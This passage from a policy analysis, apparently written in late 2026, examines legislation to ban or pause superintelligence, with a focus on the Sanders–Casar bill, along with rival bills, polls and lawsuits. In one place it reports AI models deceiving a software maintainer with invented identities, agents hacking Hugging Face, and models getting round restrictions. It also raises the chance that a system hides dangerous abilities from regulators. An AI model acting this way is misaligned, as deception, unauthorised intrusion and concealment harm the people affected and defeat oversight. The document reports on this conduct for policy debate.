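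In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI models' judgement by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of several models is more likely to reach that score by chance, so this model may hardly have been better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

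These results support MIRI's second objection, at least for now. If AI systems generate millions of ideas but can't tell which are promising, people have to choose, and there are far too few people to do so. The November rerun gives particular reason to doubt that judgement will improve automatically as models become more capable, since Astra is among the strongest in the world at science. But the test used only 92 pairs, and the labels are experts' opinions, which may be wrong about which research would succeed. Developers have also had little time to train models for this skill, so the test can't establish that AI will never acquire it.

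Neither study involved a system that could outwit its supervisors, so neither shows whether a superintelligence's alignment research would be safe to use. Together they suggest that AI makes rapid progress on problems people can measure, while people decide what to measure. If that continues, the shortage of human judgement would limit progress on alignment as much under Plan A as under a halt, and billions of AI researchers would help less than Alexander hopes.

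A halt could still allow existing AI agents to help with safety research. The agents in the August study were models that companies had already built, and experiments on small models could fit within MIRI's training limits. But the same agents can also make AI more capable, so inspectors would have to permit one kind of automated research while forbidding another that looks very similar.

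## Writing a ban into law and winning support for it

A treaty binds governments, so each government needs its own law to stop the companies under its control. American law matters most because most of the leading developers are American. On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill on 23 September.

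### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system would qualify if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
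- Nobody could develop or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence.
- Work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, would stop immediately.
- A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.
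- People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves them.
- The United States would seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls.

The sponsors present the pause as holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes Meta's pledge to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate. The voluntary commitments of earlier years never stopped a training run, but they gave legislators a standard to cite.

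The compute threshold is one-fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run, so the pause would cover every frontier developer. It is also ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so a company could still train a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI would forbid. The sponsors' summary does not mention limits on research into better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, in about two years a run just under the 10²⁵ threshold would match one of today's 10²⁶ runs.

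Whether the pause lasted that long would depend more on politics than on safety. A president could end it sooner by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, and senators could prolong it by holding up appointments. A better rule would tie the end of the pause to evidence about the models, although there is no agreement on what evidence would be enough.

The bill's ban has no condition for lifting it, unlike MIRI's halt and the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. Congress can repeal any law, so "permanent" is partly rhetoric. But people who worry that a halt would never end will object more to the bill than to MIRI's proposal.

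Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar has acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the domestic pause would start without waiting for them. If Chinese developers are three to seven months behind, they might catch up before the department finished hiring. Lifland would accept a similar risk, but he would resume development if talks with China failed, which the bill does not provide for.

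The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate, and Congress has not passed it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

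### Whether today's models would already be illegal

Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, they had changed the definition to a system that beats humans in most domains. The difference matters a lot for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

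| Test | Would a leading model of December 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (first summary) | Probably |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (introduced bill) | Arguable |
| Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (introduced bill) | Almost certainly not |
| Has any one precursor trait (introduced bill) | Yes |
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks (Statement on Superintelligence) | No |
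| Is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks (MIRI's sense of the word) | No |

Under the first test, a prosecutor could cite the developers' own statements. On the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released the first version of Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. A defence lawyer could cite *TASTE* in response, in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance at picking the better of two research proposals.

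The second test would lead to the same argument, but it would be less certain who would win. A court would have to list the domains, decide how to count them and choose which humans to compare the model with. A model that writes better legal memos than the average adult may still write worse ones than a good lawyer. Current models are also much better in some domains than in others, so the result would depend heavily on whether the court counted, say, each branch of mathematics separately or all of mathematics as one domain.

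The test of whether a system could destroy humanity comes closest to the danger MIRI fears, but regulators could hardly apply it in time. No safe experiment can show that a system could overthrow humanity. A capable system might also hide the ability, and officials would then learn that the company had broken the law too late to act.

The precursor traits are meant to solve this problem by catching systems earlier. They include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to hack into computers, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first trait as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in September that today's models can do this research and can get round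 restrictions to hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that millions of people use.

Reason is right about this, and there is stronger evidence for it than the sponsors' remarks. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's role in research. In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 invented several identities to fool a software maintainer. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The bill requires only one of the traits, and a leading model could easily have three.

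The bill also forbids people to develop, possess or fund such a system, or to use it inside a company. Anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model might therefore be breaking the law. The bill is much stricter here than MIRI's draft treaty, which would leave existing models in use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. But a model good enough to help discover drugs will often be good enough to speed up AI research too.

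The sponsors might reply that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies could keep a repaired model in service. That assumes somebody knows how to remove them. The ability to deceive, for example, may be inseparable from an ordinary understanding of people, since a model that can write a convincing liar in a play already has much of what it needs to deceive someone.

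Reason also objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This is the weaker half of the critique, because laws against possessing nerve gas work the same way, and if the feared harm is extinction, nobody can wait for it to happen. The problem is that the bill's list of capabilities includes speeding up research, which is one of the main reasons people want AI, whereas nerve gas has almost no legitimate use.

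The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Since nobody can reliably predict what a large training run will produce, almost any frontier developer could count as reckless. A law that required proof of intent would cover too few developers, because a company could nearly always say truthfully that it hadn't meant to create the forbidden trait.

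MIRI's treaty avoids much of this because its limits on chips and computation don't depend on a definition of superintelligence, though it also forbids a lot of harmless work. The Sanders–Casar bill has one such numerical limit, the 10²⁵ threshold, which is the easiest part of the bill to enforce. A redraft could keep that threshold and stop using the list of precursor traits as a basis for prison sentences. The department could instead treat those traits as reasons to investigate a model.

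Casar himself has started to narrow the proposal. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it. The narrower aim is close to the speed limit that Amodei proposed later that month, so such a bill might win unexpected support. Its drafters would still have to decide how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement. A waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested, is easier to write into law because it regulates when a company may use a model and mostly avoids having to define self-improvement.

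### Data centres, foreign parliaments and the courts

Sanders had tried a cruder method in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. It would also stop companies from upgrading existing ones, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. He proposed the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 March.

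This bill doesn't have to define superintelligence, and building sites are hard to hide. It would also limit any buildup of chips that could speed up AI development after a pause. But developers could still train new models on the chips already installed. The bill would slow AI development without giving officials power over any particular system.

Targeting data centres is politically attractive because people dislike them for many reasons. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose them, and the Associated Press reported growing public concern about AI's effect on the environment. Such a coalition could win a vote without agreeing about loss of control. It might then dissolve if developers found cleaner power or moved their data centres abroad.

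ControlAI drafted the bill against superintelligence now before the British Parliament. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presents it and the American bill as parts of one movement, driven by fear of systems escaping human control. A British ban could restrict the work of Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory based in Britain, but the company could move much of that work to the United States. Canadian lawmakers are campaigning for an international treaty, which makes sense because Canada has few frontier developers to restrain and its main influence is over what larger countries agree to.

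Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court order would not need a vote in Congress, but a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced, as legislators would, and with less technical help. The order also could not bind a developer in Beijing.

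### The milder bills in Congress

By early December Congress had three other serious proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up tests for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. So a bill can give officials the power to stop a model without banning superintelligence.

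| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, including systems used only inside a company | Introduced |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes; no advanced model could go on release without approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Yes; officials could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
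| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards | Revised text |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | No | In committee |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to what supporters of pacing want. Its sponsors announced their plans on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy is its only Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) if it keeps doubling every four months.

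Schiff's simpler bill would require a company to get a licence for each advanced model it wanted to release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current practice, which had already delayed GPT-5.6. But a licence for release has a serious gap. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so a check at release would have come too late.

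Trahan's bill leaves the most to the companies. It falls short of the minimum that at least 18 advocacy groups set out in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and tests both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

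The groups have done well on that last point. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

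Republicans have also proposed federal oversight. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley of Missouri, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A fine near that minimum might not deter a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

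Anthropic's own draft is the outlier. In October *Politico* published a discussion draft that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Six weeks later Amodei outlined, in an essay, a law that would let officials block dangerous models. Legislators would do well to find out which version the company's lobbyists support before treating the essay as its position.

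### What polls say about a ban

Most people in Britain and the United States tell pollsters that they want AI developed more slowly or under tighter control. Support for a ban varies greatly with the question asked.

| Sponsor | Sample and date | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, a research group | 2,444 American adults, April 2023 | A pause on some AI research | 51% for, 25% against |
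| AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | 1,001 American voters, July 2023 | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A law making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% for |
| ControlAI, same poll | The same | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% for |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults, spring 2025 | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or faster development with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
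| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% chose one of these |

The British poll is the clearest test of how wording affects support because the same people answered both questions. Support was 27 percentage points lower for a ban than for requiring proof of safety. Majorities backed both, but the larger majority backed something like a licensing law, so advocates of a ban can't fairly cite that result as support for a ban.

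The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent has a similar problem, because it combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it after proof of safety. The second group might be happy with the MONITOR Act or Plan A. The figure is good evidence of public opposition to rushing, since only 5 per cent of the same sample wanted fast, unregulated development, but it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban.

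Mentioning experts also seems to raise support. YouGov asked about the 2023 open letter in questions that began by listing alarmed technology leaders, and found 58 to 61 per cent support for a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities described the debate more neutrally at about the same time and found 51 per cent. The gap is modest and could have other causes.

None of the pollsters asked people to choose between a halt and its likely drawbacks. Gallup mentioned slower development, which understates the effect of twenty years without better models, and no pollster asked about losing a chatbot that the respondent already used. Four of the six rows come from groups that campaign for or favour tighter control, and these groups may have chosen questions likely to produce agreement. All the polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they may understate current alarm.

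Agreeing with a pollster also takes less conviction than changing one's vote. But politicians seem to think the issue is starting to matter in elections. The Associated Press reported in September that possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed out AI proposals within a few weeks. Axios thought Sanders had seen an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if his bill did not advance.

### Whether asking for a ban helps or hurts

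People who fear the same catastrophe disagree sharply about whether to campaign for a ban. Advocates say that politicians can't support an idea nobody has openly asked for. They add that if even the boldest proposal is modest, companies will call it extreme. Incrementalists reply that campaigning for a ban uses up their credibility with officials, turns AI safety into a partisan cause and takes attention from laws that could pass.

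Some experts hold the second view about the Sanders–Casar bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". But several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

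Advocates of a ban can find some evidence in California that companies will call even modest rules extreme. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and be able to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mostly requires disclosure. Incrementalists can cite that law as evidence that milder rules can pass.

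Incrementalists have had more success passing laws. No country has banned superintelligence, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. But these requirements fall far short of a power to stop a dangerous training run, so they are weak evidence that small steps will add up to the protection either side thinks is needed.

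The timing gives some reason to doubt that the demand for a ban made the stronger federal bills possible. Campaigners had publicly called for a pause or a halt for more than three years before July 2026, yet as late as that June the leading bipartisan draft in the House would still have overridden state laws. The shift to stronger bills came within six months of the Hugging Face attack, so events seem to have moved legislators much more quickly than the campaigners' arguments had.

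That doesn't settle the question, because legislators in a crisis use ideas that somebody has already prepared, and ControlAI had been briefing them since 2024. That summer there was also AISI's incident, the open letter from AI company employees, rapidly improving models and an approaching election. Because all of this happened in one country within a few months, comparing dates can't show how much the campaign for a ban contributed, and there is no similar country without such a campaign to compare it with.

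In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, on animal rights and climate campaigns. A radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement through radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not through radical demands. Sanders and MIRI have radical demands and conventional tactics, so these results give no particular reason to expect that their campaign makes milder bills look more reasonable. Attitudes in an online experiment may also be a poor guide to votes in Congress.

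The feared polarisation has not happened yet, at least along the usual political lines. Sanders and Bannon attended the same AI conference in September, Hawley has a testing bill, and the Statement on Superintelligence has signatories from the left and the right. The bill to ban development is more partisan. Its two sponsors are progressives who present it as a fight against "AI oligarchs", and it would create a new cabinet department, which few Republicans would welcome whatever they thought about AI. A ban proposed without the department and the slogans would be a fairer test of whether the idea itself divides people by party.

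There is also little sign that the ban has displaced laws that could pass. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act both appeared after it, from different sponsors. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and also signed the September letter asking for audits and binding standards, and Public Citizen signed the letter before joining the lawsuit. These groups evidently think they can do both. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is more likely to displace other laws, because a weak federal law could lead Congress to consider the matter settled just when it was ready to pass something stronger.
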